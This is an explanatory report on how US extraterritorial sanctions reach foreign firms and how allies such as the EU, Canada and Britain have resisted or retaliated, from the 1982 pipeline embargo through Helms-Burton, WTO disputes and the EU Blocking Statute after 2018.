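# Whether allies can resist or penalize US extraterritorial sanctions

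## How US sanctions reach companies outside the United States

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade or finance that a government imposes to punish a foreign state, company or person, or to change its conduct. Governments ordinarily require only their own citizens and companies, and anyone doing business on their territory, to comply. Sanctions become extraterritorial when a state applies them to what foreigners do outside its borders. The United States has gone furthest in doing this because companies in most countries need dollars, American customers or American technology, and the US government can threaten to cut off access to them. The practice affects allies as well as adversaries, and some allies have wanted their firms to trade with Cuba or Iran when the US government wanted that trade to stop. Allies here are states tied to the United States by a defence treaty or close partnership,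 chiefly the EU members, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers most US sanctions. Its main tool is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) list. According to OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), US persons may not deal with anyone on the list and must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person. US persons are citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, everyone inside the country, and American companies, including their foreign branches. The same ban covers any company at least half owned by listed persons, even if the company itself is not listed. OFAC can publish a general licence to permit a class of otherwise forbidden transactions, often until a set date. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago,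 counts nearly 20,000 entries on the list today, up from fewer than 1,000 in 2000.

### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions are prohibitions that apply to US persons and to transactions with a US link. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Abely and Anderson, 2026) uses Amazon as an example of the ordinary case, in which an American company breaks an American rule. In 2020 Amazon agreed to pay nearly $135,000 for, among other things, selling goods into Crimea, Iran and Syria.

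Secondary sanctions are penalties threatened against foreigners for dealings that have no US link. OFAC has warned foreign banks that, under the main US sanctions order on Russia, handling a significant transaction for a blocked person can lead to a full freeze of their assets or the loss of their accounts at US banks. A Turkish bank that moved lira for a blocked Russian arms maker would run this risk even though the deal involved no Americans or dollars. There are exceptions for trade in goods such as food and medicine. The United States first adopted secondary sanctions in 1996, against Cuba, Iran and Libya.

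### A dollar payment through New York

The line between the two categories is less clear when foreigners pay each other in dollars. Suppose a French manufacturer sells pumps to an Iranian buyer for $1 million, and the buyer pays through a bank in Dubai. The manufacturer's bank in Paris keeps its dollars in an account at a New York bank, its correspondent, and the Dubai bank does the same at another New York bank. On the buyer's instruction, the Dubai bank's correspondent takes $1 million out of the Dubai bank's account and sends it to the Paris bank's correspondent through their accounts at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Paris bank's correspondent then adds the money to the Paris bank's account, and the Paris bank pays the manufacturer.

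The pumps never entered the United States, but two US persons handled the money and so supplied a financial service for trade with Iran, which US law forbids without a licence. This gives the United States jurisdiction, which also covers the foreigners involved because US law prohibits causing someone else's violation. The U.S. Departments of Commerce, the Treasury and Justice's *Tri-Seal Compliance Note* (2024) sets out the government's theory that a foreign person who routes a prohibited payment through the US financial system causes a US bank to break the rules. Civil liability can be strict, so OFAC may fine a company that did not know it was doing anything prohibited. Criminal liability requires wilfulness and carries up to 20 years in prison.

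Abely and Anderson call this basis for enforcement "currency-based jurisdiction", a term they take from earlier scholars. In one of their cases, a tobacco manufacturer in Mumbai shipped from India to North Korea and agreed to pay $332,500 because the customer had paid in dollars. They coded all 127 enforcement actions that OFAC published between January 2017 and January 2025. Dollar clearing was the only US link in 18 of them and one link among others in eight more. Those 26 actions made up a fifth of the total but 60% of the roughly $3.2 billion in penalties and settlements. The share of the money is so high because of a few big banks, with Standard Chartered alone accounting for about a third of the money in the 26 actions. Even so, a large part of US enforcement by value would need another legal basis if this one no longer held.

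A company can avoid clearing dollars through New York by transferring money between two accounts at the same bank or, normally, by paying in euros. If the US had only primary sanctions, European firms could trade with Iran by invoicing in euros instead of dollars.

### What a firm with no US link stands to lose

Through secondary sanctions, OFAC can put a non-US company itself on the SDN list, which bars US persons from buying from it, selling to it or holding its money. The company loses access to the American market and, because dollar payments clear through US banks, to the dollar. Many non-American companies, especially banks, will also stop dealing with a listed company, according to Göcke (2026) in *The Increasing Extraterritoriality of EU Sanctions Law*. For a foreign bank, OFAC can take the narrower step of forbidding US banks to keep correspondent accounts for it. US export controls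 also apply to some products made abroad with American technology.

Among banks that reported at least one correspondent, the share with a dollar correspondent fell from 87% before a US sanctions listing to 28% after it, according to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of research on correspondent banking. The share with a euro correspondent fell from 85% to 22%. Part of the euro decline must reflect European measures, because the EU and the UK often listed the same banks, but the listed banks also lost dollar services from European and Asian banks. The dollar network is also more concentrated than the euro network. Ten banks hold 77% of its connectivity, compared with 51% for the euro network, on a measure that scores each bank by how well connected its partners are.

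In 2026 the Trump administration launched "Operation Economic Outcast" against foreign institutions that help Iran reach the financial system. Some officials fear that aggressive limits on dollar transactions could disrupt legitimate payments, according to Banking Exchange's *Billions in Iranian Funds Continue to Flow Through US Banks*.

### BNP Paribas and the price of non-compliance

European banks learned what breaching US sanctions could cost from the prosecution of BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France. The bank admitted in the US Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (June 2014) that its Geneva subsidiary handled a large part of Sudan's trade finance from 2002 to 2007, while Sudan was under a US embargo. By 2006, the letters of credit the subsidiary managed (bank promises to pay a seller) covered about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. More than 90% of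 these letters were in dollars.

US banks screen payment messages with software that looks for sanctioned names, so BNP staff left the names out. They also used other banks, mostly Arab ones, as fronts. A Sudanese bank would transfer dollars to a front bank's account within BNP Geneva, which involved no clearing. A day or two later, the front bank sent the same sum through New York in its own name. In 2004, an American law firm advised BNP that US sanctions applied to dollar payments cleared in the United States, but suggested that BNP itself might escape penalties if an unaffiliated American bank did the clearing. BNP then moved the business to such a bank. Further legal opinions in 2006 no longer supported that suggestion, but BNP continued doing business with Sudan for almost another year, with Cuba until 2010 and with an Iranian-controlled company until 2012.

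BNP Paribas was charged with conspiring to violate two US statutes by sending at least $8.83 billion through the American financial system for sanctioned parties. Prosecutors therefore relied on primary sanctions and did not need to argue that a French bank may never deal with Sudan. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* divides the $8.9736 billion penalty into a forfeiture of $8.8336 billion and a fine of $140 million. The forfeiture matched the whole sum the bank had moved, not its profit on the business. New York's financial regulator also required 13 employees to leave, including the group's chief operating officer, and suspended dollar clearing for a year in the business lines concerned. Firstpost, drawing on Reuters, reported that the regulator had proposed the clearing ban as one condition for letting BNP keep its New York licence.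 Losing that licence could have hurt a global bank more than the fine.

BNP Paribas became the first financial institution convicted and sentenced for violating US sanctions when a federal judge sentenced it in May 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*. The judge expected the forfeiture to deter others, but BNP was an extreme offender that hid what it was doing, ignored its own compliance officers and was slow to hand over records. A bank that traded openly with Sudan in euros would have faced little risk under the same legal theory.

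### Overcompliance

Many banks refuse business that no sanctions law forbids. They overcomply because they could lose far more than they would earn. Suppose a bank would earn €20,000 in fees on a lawful shipment to Iran. If it values its access to dollars at €5 billion and sees a one in 100,000 chance of losing that access over the shipment, the expected loss is €50,000, so it declines. Checking the customer's owners and trading partners also costs money, and this alone may use up the fee. A general licence removes most of the legal risk, but the bank still has to pay for the checks.

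Banks also cut ties with other banks, which the industry calls de-risking. The Congressional Research Service (2022) notes that some banks complain that US due-diligence rules make correspondent accounts in troubled countries too costly, while others reply that sanctions evaders have used such accounts and that the scrutiny is deserved. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary reports evidence of de-risking's effect in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia. Unsanctioned banks there lost dollar, euro and pound connections instead of picking up the dollar business of their sanctioned rivals. The researchers consider de-risking the likely cause, though they could observe only the severed relationships and not the motives.

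The hardest part of the problem for allied governments is that a bank can refuse to handle trade with Iran even when its government says the trade is lawful and the bank agrees.

### The dispute over jurisdiction

No general treaty sets out how far a state may regulate conduct abroad, so customary international law applies. Abely and Anderson list six accepted connections that can justify such regulation: conduct in the state's territory, effects there, conduct by its nationals, injury to its nationals, threats to its fundamental security interests, and certain crimes that any state may prosecute. Other connections may also qualify. The state must have a genuine connection to what it regulates or, on another reading of the law, must act reasonably.

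The United States defends its jurisdiction over dollar clearing on territorial grounds, arguing that a bank in New York moves the money and that a state may decide what services its own banks provide and to whom. The US government therefore classes these cases as primary sanctions. For secondary sanctions, Göcke explains, it interprets territoriality very broadly, so that foreign conduct qualifies if it could affect US territory. Defenders can also argue that putting foreigners on a sanctions list does not regulate them, because the United States is only choosing who may use its banks and its market, and a European firm remains free to choose Iranian customers over American ones.

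Critics answer that a firm that cannot survive without dollars has no real choice. Abely and Anderson cite two objections to basing jurisdiction on dollar clearing. The law professor William Dodge doubts that passing a payment between two foreigners through New York has a substantial effect in the United States, and Patrick Terry considers the clearing too small a part of the transaction to supply a territorial link. Dodge also argues that the president may lack authority under US law to exceed the limits of international law, because the main US sanctions statute covers only persons and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" and American courts try to read statutes consistently with international law. Abely and Anderson leave the question open. The objections carry more weight against secondary sanctions, since in the clearing cases part of the transaction did take place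 in New York.

The EU has long held that extraterritorial sanctions violate international law, and its Council's guidelines commit it not to use them. Its measures against Russia have made that position harder to defend. Göcke traces the change through successive sanctions packages. Since October 2022 the EU has been able to freeze the assets of foreigners who help others circumvent its sanctions. In February 2023 it began restricting exports to companies outside Russia that support the Russian arms industry, first in Iran and later in China, India, Turkey and elsewhere. In June 2024 it gained the power to bar EU companies from dealing with foreign banks that use Russia's payment-messaging system.

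The EU's strongest tool is a power to ban exports of sensitive goods to an entire country that fails to stop their resale to Russia. After leaving it unused for some years, the EU first used it on 23 April 2026, when it prohibited exports of computer-controlled machine tools and radios to Kyrgyzstan (Ropes & Gray, *The EU's 20th Sanctions Package Against Russia*, 2026). The same package sanctioned an oil terminal in Indonesia, which Ukrinform described as the first port in a third country to face EU sanctions, and banned transactions with four banks in Azerbaijan, Kyrgyzstan and Laos (Kharon, 2026).

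Göcke finds the EU's measures narrower and more cautious than US ones, and the EU's power to freeze assets is still tied in some way to evasion by EU persons. Much of the burden also falls on EU companies, which must write bans on resale to Russia into their contracts. But a Kyrgyz bank that loses European business over conduct legal in Kyrgyzstan is in much the same position as a French bank facing OFAC. This makes it harder for European governments to object to the method of American sanctions, though they can still object to their scope or purpose.

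### Three aims

Allied governments have pursued three different aims in responding to US extraterritorial sanctions, and a measure that fails at one may still serve another. *Extraterritorial sanctions on trade and investments and European responses* (Stoll, Blockmans and colleagues, 2020), a study for the European Parliament, sorts the options by whether they contest the legality of US measures, counter their legal effect or reduce Europe's economic vulnerability. Sorting measures by what they are meant to change makes their results easier to judge.

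To protect companies from US sanctions, allies have to change the companies' incentives so that they can continue lawful trade despite the American threat. The main attempt is the EU's Blocking Statute, which forbids EU operators to comply with listed foreign sanctions laws. For such protection to work, a bank's risk managers must consider it more important than losing access to dollars and American customers.

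To route trade around the sanctions, companies need a way to pay that involves no American bank. This removes the link that primary sanctions depend on, but OFAC can still list anyone who runs or uses the route. Alternative payment routes do grow under pressure from sanctions. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that for banks in Belarus, the yuan almost never offered the shortest payment path abroad in 2021, but by 2025 it did so for about 20% of foreign institutions. Outside the four heavily sanctioned economies, the yuan's share rose by only about one percentage point.

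Allies that penalize the United States are trying to change Washington's decisions rather than those of firms. Tariffs, exclusion from public contracts or withheld supplies might persuade an administration to drop a sanction or never impose it, even if European banks were no more willing to defy US sanctions. The allies would have to control something the United States needs and accept the risk of retaliation for using it.

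## Disputes in which Washington gave way, 1982 to 2020

### The Siberian pipeline embargo

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a 3,000-mile pipeline to bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and it planned to triple its exports there. It bought most of the compressor stations, which push the gas along the line, from Creusot-Loire in France, Mannesmann in West Germany and Nuovo Pignone in Italy, and some from John Brown in Scotland. All four companies relied on patents held by the American manufacturer General Electric (GE) for a crucial component, according to Hardt and Gold's *Soviet Gas Pipeline* (1982), a briefing for the US Congress. European governments wanted the gas as an alternative to Middle Eastern oil and wanted the orders for factories that were short of work. The Reagan administration feared that the gas would give Moscow leverage over NATO members and earn it money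 to buy Western technology.

Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. President Reagan, who held Moscow partly responsible, banned sales of American oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. This stopped GE from exporting $175 million of rotors and other parts, but a French company, Alsthom-Atlantique, could make the rotors under a GE licence. On 18 June 1982 Reagan therefore extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies producing under American licences, even for goods that did not originate in the United States. The extension also covered existing contracts. A manufacturer had to choose between owing damages to its Soviet customer and risking all its trade with the United States, as Cogswell explains in *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo* (1984).

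On 22 July the French government told its companies to deliver on schedule. On 3 August the British trade secretary ordered four companies, including John Brown, to honour their Soviet contracts. He used the Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which Parliament had passed in response to American antitrust cases. According to Voetelink's *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (2022), the act lets the government forbid compliance with foreign orders and stops British courts from enforcing certain foreign judgments. It also lets British companies recover the punitive part of multiple damages they have paid abroad. Dresser France's parent company in Dallas told it to stop work on 21 compressors for the Soviet Union, but the French industry ministry told it to finish them, citing a 1959 law on requisitions for national needs.

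In late August a freighter left Le Havre with three of the compressors. Washington cut off Dresser France and Creusot-Loire from all American goods, services and technology, and the commerce secretary, Malcolm Baldrige, said he hoped this would dissuade other firms. Within days four senior officials, including Baldrige, advised Reagan to soften the penalties, and from September the penalties covered only oil and gas equipment and technology. Nuovo Pignone still shipped two compressors, John Brown six turbines and the West German firm AEG-Kanis two turbines, and each company received the narrower penalty.

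The European Community, the EU's predecessor, sent Washington its legal objections in August. It argued that a company has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated, so Dresser France was French regardless of its owner. It also argued that goods and technology have no nationality, and that Washington could not cite a threat to its security because Reagan had based the embargo on foreign policy. The Community noted that US law forbids American companies to join foreign boycotts of friendly countries. Some of the administration's lawyers doubted the embargo's legal basis, although *The Reagan Pipeline Sanctions* (2016) calls theirs a minority view.

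A Dutch court agreed with the Europeans on 17 September. A French company had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, for delivery to the Soviet Union. According to Quimbee's *Compagnie Europeenne des Petroles S.A. v. Sensor Nederland B.V*, the seller, Sensor Nederland, refused to supply them because it had an American parent and considered itself bound by the embargo. The District Court in The Hague found that nationality did not appear to justify the American rule and ordered Sensor to honour the contract.

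Opposition also grew in Congress. The House of Representatives passed a bill against the embargo on 29 September, but an amendment allowed repeal only if the president certified that the Soviet Union was not using forced labour on the projects. Hardt and Gold thought this was inherently difficult to prove. According to Cogswell, a House committee later estimated that the controls on gas transmission equipment had led to the loss of more than $850 million in exports and at least 25,000 jobs.

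By November the secretary of state, George Shultz, had negotiated a paper with the allies on trade with the Soviet bloc, and their final approval depended on changes to the sanctions. The National Security Council's minutes (1982) for 9 November record the argument. Shultz expected the Soviet Union to finish the pipeline eventually and thought the sanctions would look like a failure if they were still in force then. Baldrige thought the sanctions were at their most effective and would weaken as companies found ways around them. He also warned that Alsthom-Atlantique would take GE's business if the ban on American exports stayed. The defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, described the paper as mostly "an agreement to consider an agreement" and wanted to keep some leverage over the allies.

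Reagan announced on 13 November that he was lifting the December and June measures. His *Diary Entry* (1982) for the day of the meeting calls the allied agreement more effective than the sanctions. Under the agreement, the allies promised not to sign new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied the subject together, according to the White House's *National Security Decision Directive Number 66* (1982). France dissociated itself from the accord within days because President Mitterrand had refused to give anything in exchange for the end of the embargo, The Press reported in *France remains apart from gasline accord* (1982). Washington did not give up its legal claim, and it had already refused a European request to include a joint study of extraterritoriality in the agreement.

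Allied defiance explains this retreat better than American business losses do. Even Weinberger proposed to cancel the penalties on European companies and to stop enforcing the June rules while the studies continued. Much of the argument on 9 November concerned the ban on American exporters, where the losses of GE and the machinery maker Caterpillar mattered. Nobody at the meeting raised the Dutch judgment. The paper let Reagan present the decision as a success, and Weinberger believed that the allies would not have negotiated it if the sanctions had not hurt them. But the paper committed the allies to little apart from the pause in gas contracts.

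The allies also had an easier task than they would face later. The companies risked losing American equipment and services, whereas a firm on the SDN list today loses access to dollars. The companies also had finished goods to deliver, and their governments had formally ordered them to do so. Japan, which also objected to the embargo, expected it to delay its own oil and gas project off Sakhalin by at least a year.

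### Helms-Burton and the Iran-Libya act

Congress passed the Helms-Burton Act in March 1996, weeks after Cuban jets shot down two small planes belonging to a Cuban exile group. Title III lets Americans sue foreign companies in US courts for "trafficking" in property that Cuba confiscated from them. Title IV bars those companies' executives from the United States. In August the Iran and Libya Sanctions Act added penalties for foreign companies that made large investments in either country's energy industry. The investment threshold for penalties later fell from $40 million to $20 million. According to Irish parliamentary records from that October, the EU shared the American aims on Cuban democracy and terrorism but objected to the extraterritorial effects of both laws (Oireachtas, 1996).

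Canada amended its Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act on 9 October 1996, and Mexico passed a similar law that month. Canadian courts may not enforce Helms-Burton judgments, and a Canadian company that loses such a case can sue the American claimant in Canada for the same amount. If a Miami court awarded $10 million against a Canadian mining company, the company could try to recover that sum from whatever the winner owns in Canada. This deters an American corporation with Canadian factories more than it deters an exile family with no property there.

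Canada also forbade companies on its territory to follow American instructions about trade with Cuba. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves, but put them back within weeks, after the government opened an inquiry. Britain again used its 1980 act. The EU's Blocking Statute, adopted on 22 November 1996, banned compliance and created a similar right to recover damages.

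The EU also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that Helms-Burton broke its rules on trade in goods and services. Washington considered the law a matter of national security, and a speaker at a U.S. House hearing argued that it lay outside the WTO's scope. Both sides had reason to avoid a ruling. A European victory might have turned Congress against the WTO, which was only two years old, and an American one would have shown every other government how to excuse trade barriers on security grounds.

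The United States and the EU settled on 11 April 1997, three days before the EU was due to argue its case, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S., Europeans Sidestep Trade Fight Over Cuba Sanctions*. The United States would keep Title III suspended while its allies promoted democracy in Cuba, and President Clinton would ask Congress for the power to waive Title IV. The EU would suspend its complaint. It could restart the case if Washington acted against a European company under either law, European Sources Online (1997) reported that week.

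The Iran-Libya act soon produced a harder case. Total, a French oil company, took 40% of a multibillion-dollar contract to develop Iran's South Pars gas field, and Gazprom of Russia and Petronas of Malaysia took 30% each. In a briefing published by the American Presidency Project, a US official said that the administration had made every effort to break up the deal, that Clinton had written to the French president, Jacques Chirac, and that the Europeans had threatened retaliation.

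On 18 May 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright determined that the law covered the investment but waived the sanctions as "important to the national interest", in the words of the State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State Iran and Libya Sanctions Act (ILSA)*. She did not use the law's option to exempt whole countries, but she said that other EU companies investing in Iran could expect the same treatment, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Waives Sanctions on Foreign Firms Over Iran Gas Contract*.

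On the same day, the EU and the United States concluded a wider agreement in which Washington promised to resist new extraterritorial sanctions. The EU promised to withhold government support, such as loans, from future investments in illegally expropriated property, including property in Cuba. These rules were not legally binding, and the EU would apply them only when the president could waive Title IV for the EU, according to the texts quoted in Smis and Van der Borght's *The EU-U.S. Compromise on the Helms-Burton and D'Amato Acts* (1999). Congress never granted that power, so the rules never took effect. The month after the agreement, one speaker at a House International Relations Committee hearing, *The Impact of Sanctions on U.S. Policy Interests*, complained that Clinton had obtained few firm commitments in exchange for the South Pars waiver.

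*Building Resilience Against Secondary Sanctions in an Increasingly Polarized World* (Mas Palacios, 2021) credits the Blocking Statute and the WTO case with forcing Washington to settle. The dates support only part of this claim. Clinton first suspended Title III in July 1996, four months before the EU adopted the statute. EU foreign ministers had listed possible reprisals the day before the suspension, so the threat of a response may have influenced him, but the statute itself could not have. Voetelink notes that the EU never had to invoke the statute in the 1990s. The WTO case is a more plausible cause of the April 1997 deal, which came three days before the hearing. It explains the South Pars waiver less well, because the panel's authority had lapsed in April 1998 after a year of inactivity.

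The president's power to waive a measure seems to have mattered most. Title III and the Iran-Libya act both let the president hold back, and Clinton did. Title IV had no such clause, and it stayed in force although the same allies objected just as strongly. The State Department used it to bar executives of Sherritt, a Canadian mining company, from the United States. Allied pressure could persuade a president who already wanted to avoid a trade war to hold back, but not Congress to change the law. American exporters formed a lobby against unilateral sanctions in 1997, too late to explain the first suspension.

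The settlement could last only as long as presidents kept suspending Title III, which they did every six months for more than two decades. President Trump then let the suspension lapse, and the right to sue took full effect on 2 May 2019. The EU protested and mentioned its WTO rights but did not revive the case that year.

### Retaliation under WTO rulings

Allies have also penalized the United States itself by raising tariffs after winning disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A panel of trade experts first rules on a complaint. Until 2019 the losing side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members. The Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits, adopts rulings and oversees compliance, according to the International Trade Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department. Only a consensus of all members can reject a ruling, so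 no single country can veto one. If the loser does not comply within a reasonable time, the winner can ask to raise tariffs on the loser's goods, and arbitrators set a yearly limit, normally equal to the trade the winner has lost.

This procedure has led, or nearly led, to retaliation against the United States in several disputes. The EU, Canada, Mexico and Japan imposed duties from 2005 over the Byrd Amendment, a US law that gave the revenue from anti-dumping duties to the American companies that had asked for the duties. Brazil came close to retaliating over US cotton subsidies in 2010. The table sets out four other cases.

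| Dispute | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Steel tariffs, 2003 | The EU threatened duties on about $2.2 billion of US goods | President Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December 2003, before the EU acted |
| Export tax breaks, 2004 | Arbitrators allowed the EU $4.04 billion a year, and its duties began on 1 March 2004 | Congress repealed the tax break in October 2004, and the EU lifted its duties in January 2005 |
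| Meat labelling, 2015 | Arbitrators allowed Canada C$1.05 billion and Mexico $228 million a year | Congress repealed the labelling rules for beef and pork on 18 December 2015, before either country acted |
| Boeing subsidies, 2020 | Arbitrators allowed the EU $3.99 billion a year, and its duties began on 10 November 2020 | Both sides suspended their aircraft duties in March 2021 and agreed in June to extend this for five years |

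In March 2002, President Bush imposed three-year tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel. The EU, Japan, South Korea and five other WTO members challenged them, and the Appellate Body ruled against the United States on 10 November 2003. Countries hit by such emergency tariffs could retaliate without waiting for arbitrators, so the EU planned to retaliate in mid-December. Its list of targets included citrus fruit from Florida and textiles from the Carolinas, where Bush needed votes in 2004. He withdrew the tariffs less than four weeks after the ruling. American manufacturers that bought steel had complained about higher prices since 2002 without success, which suggests that the EU's deadline was decisive. But Bush was also reviewing the tariffs at their halfway point that autumn, and he said he ended them because conditions in the steel industry had improved.

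The dispute over export taxes took longer. The WTO had ruled that a US tax break for exporters was an illegal subsidy, and it also ruled against the replacement Congress passed in 2000. Arbitrators approved retaliation in August 2002, but the EU waited until March 2004 to impose an extra duty of 5% on selected goods. It then added one percentage point each month, which gave more and more American exporters a reason to press Congress for repeal. The duty had reached 12% when Bush signed the repeal into law in October. The same law gave manufacturers large new tax deductions, so Congress could comply without leaving most exporters worse off. It also let some companies keep the old benefit under existing contracts, but Congress removed that exception in May 2006, when the EU was about to raise its duties again.

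Business lobbying was probably more important in the labelling case. US law required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animals were born, raised and slaughtered. Meatpackers had to keep Canadian and Mexican livestock separate, and many bought fewer foreign animals to avoid the expense. American packers and many cattle producers opposed the rule for years and lost a challenge in the federal courts. The House voted for repeal by 300 to 131 in June 2015, three weeks after the last WTO appeal failed, and Congress completed the repeal eleven days after the arbitrators announced how much retaliation Canada and Mexico could impose. The packers had the same interests before and after the ruling, but now winemakers and other exporters on Canada's list of targets had a reason to support them.

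Washington gave way less clearly over Boeing. The United States had won a parallel case about European support for Airbus and put duties on $7.5 billion of EU goods in October 2019, a year before the EU could respond. Washington State repealed the disputed tax break for Boeing in the spring of 2020, and US officials then argued that the EU no longer had grounds to retaliate. Each side was now harming the other's aircraft maker during the worst slump in the history of air travel, and the new Biden administration wanted better relations with Europe. Because the EU had imposed its own duties, it could offer to lift them in exchange for an end to the American ones.

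Retaliation of this kind avoids the main weakness of blocking laws, since a customs service can collect a tariff without any bank or exporter having to defy the US Treasury. But the sums are small. The largest award, $4.04 billion a year, is less than half of what BNP Paribas alone forfeited and paid in fines in 2014. All four disputes concerned ordinary commercial policies that had influential American opponents or that Congress could replace. Sanctions on Iran or Cuba have fewer organized opponents in the United States. The EU might also have won very little over Helms-Burton, because the law caused hardly any measurable loss of trade while Title III was suspended.

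### After the Appellate Body

The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case. The United States accused it of exceeding its mandate and blocked every new appointment, and by 11 December 2019 only one member remained. That member's term ended a year later. Panels still issue reports, but the Dispute Settlement Body cannot adopt a report during an appeal. A government that loses can therefore appeal to a tribunal with no judges and prevent its opponent from getting permission to retaliate. The Boeing case avoided this only because the Appellate Body had ruled on it in March 2019.

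In December 2022 World Trade Organization (WTO) panels rejected the US claim that national security justified its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. Washington replied that only the United States can judge its own security interests, and in January 2023 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members and so cannot hear the case. It would probably respond the same way to a ruling against its sanctions. The EU, Canada, Japan and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

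In 2021 the EU changed its law so that it can retaliate when a country blocks a case in this way and refuses arbitration. This restores the penalty, but without the WTO's permission, so the United States could treat retaliatory duties as illegal and respond with its own. American exporters lobbying Congress could also no longer say that the United States had lost a case it had agreed to respect.

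Allies have tried retaliation without a ruling. In June 2018 the EU put duties on €2.8 billion of American goods in response to the steel and aluminium tariffs, and in July Canada put duties on C$16.6 billion. The American tariffs on European metal stayed for more than three years, until the Biden administration replaced them with quotas. Canada and Mexico were exempted much sooner, in May 2019. Trump wanted Congress to approve a new North American trade agreement, and Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, had said that it would not pass while the tariffs remained. Grassley represented Iowa, whose pork farmers were losing sales because of Mexican duties.

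## The Blocking Statute and the return of Iran sanctions, 2018 to 2025

Because of President Clinton's waivers in the 1990s, the Blocking Statute faced no real test until 8 May 2018, when President Trump took the United States out of the 2015 nuclear deal. Under that deal, Iran had limited its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Trump gave foreign companies 90 or 180 days, depending on their business, to leave Iran. In June, France, Germany, the UK and the EU asked the United States to exempt European companies, and in July it refused. Iran's main gain from the deal was trade, so the EU needed European companies to stay. It turned to the Blocking Statute, which *The Renaissance of the Blocking Statute* (2018) calls "an all but forgotten instrument".

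### What the statute requires

The Blocking Statute, formally the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), counters only the foreign laws listed in its annex. Since the 2018 update, the annex has contained six US statutes and two sets of US regulations, all on Cuba or Iran. The Iran laws penalize, among other things, making large investments in Iran's oil industry, buying Iranian oil, and giving significant support to Iranians on the SDN list.

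The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add laws to the annex or remove them by a delegated act, which does not need the full legislative procedure. The act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within two months, a period either can extend by four months. A few governments cannot block an addition, because the Council needs a large majority to object. The Commission adopted the Iran update on 6 June 2018, and it took effect on 7 August, when the first US sanctions returned.

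Article 11 applies the statute to EU citizens living in the EU, companies incorporated there, most foreign residents, and anyone else working there in a professional capacity. It also covers some shipping companies based outside the EU but controlled by EU nationals. The ban therefore applies to an American bank's German subsidiary but not to a German bank's Dubai subsidiary, although the German parent may not use that subsidiary to comply with the US sanctions on its behalf.

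Article 2 requires anyone whose economic interests are affected by a listed law to tell the Commission within 30 days of finding out. In a company, this duty falls on the directors and managers. Under Article 4, foreign judgments and official decisions based on the listed laws have no effect in the EU, so a Spanish court could not enforce a Helms-Burton award.

Article 5 forbids compliance with the listed laws "actively or by deliberate omission". A company can ask the Commission for permission to comply if refusing would seriously damage its interests or those of the EU, and a committee of national officials votes on each draft decision. The European Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* describes these authorisations as exceptions for specific and well-founded cases.

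Article 6 entitles companies to recover losses, including legal costs, caused by the listed laws. A company that wins can have the defendant's European assets seized and sold, including shares in EU companies. States normally have immunity in foreign courts for their official acts, so a company would struggle to recover anything from the US Treasury. It would have a better chance against an American who had sued under Helms-Burton.

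Article 9 leaves penalties to the member states, which must make them "effective, proportional and dissuasive". The maximum fine is €500,000 in Germany, about €600,000 in Spain and about €90,000 in Italy.

The Commission's 2018 guidance also told companies that they remained free to start, continue or end business in Iran. A manufacturer could therefore leave because its Iranian customers paid late, but not because it feared OFAC. Whether leaving was legal depended on the company's motive, which a company can usually keep private.

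### The companies that left

Total, the oil company that won a US waiver for its South Pars investment in 1998, signed a new contract for the same gas field in 2017. In May 2018 it announced that it would leave the project unless Washington granted another waiver. US banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing, and American investors held over 30% of its shares. Iran's oil minister confirmed Total's departure in August.

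The shipping line Maersk stopped taking new Iranian business. The carmaker PSA, which had sold about 445,000 vehicles in Iran in 2017, suspended its joint ventures there. Renault followed, and Siemens stopped accepting new orders. Daimler dropped its plans for Iran in the week the updated statute took effect. Later that month British Airways and Air France announced that they would end their flights to Tehran and gave commercial reasons, which the statute allowed. Airbus had delivered only three of the 100 aircraft Iran Air had ordered. Airbus's planes contained enough American parts to need US licences, which the Treasury revoked.

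Even the EU's own bank, the European Investment Bank, stayed out of Iran. The EU changed the bank's mandate in 2018 so that it could lend for projects there, but the bank's president, Werner Hoyer, said it could not play an active role. The bank raises much of its money on international capital markets, where it depends on American investors and dollars.

SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, faced the same conflict. It is an EU company, and Washington had warned that it could be sanctioned if it kept serving listed Iranian banks. On 5 November 2018, when the second set of US sanctions returned, SWIFT announced that it was suspending some Iranian banks. It called the decision regrettable and said it had acted to protect the stability of the global financial system, without mentioning US sanctions. The disconnected banks could still receive European money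 in principle, but few European banks would arrange payments by other means.

Goods trade between the EU and Iran grew from about €8 billion in 2015 to €14 billion in 2016 and €21 billion in 2017. It was still about €18 billion in 2018, because most of the sanctions returned late in the year, but fell to about €5 billion in 2019. It then stayed between roughly €4.5 billion and just over €5 billion a year through 2024. Most of the lost imports were oil. Iran's recession and falling currency also reduced its purchases from Europe, so the statute's failure to protect exporters does not explain the whole decline. But refiners in Italy and Greece bought almost no Iranian oil even during the 180 days from November 2018 when Washington exempted both countries from its oil sanctions.

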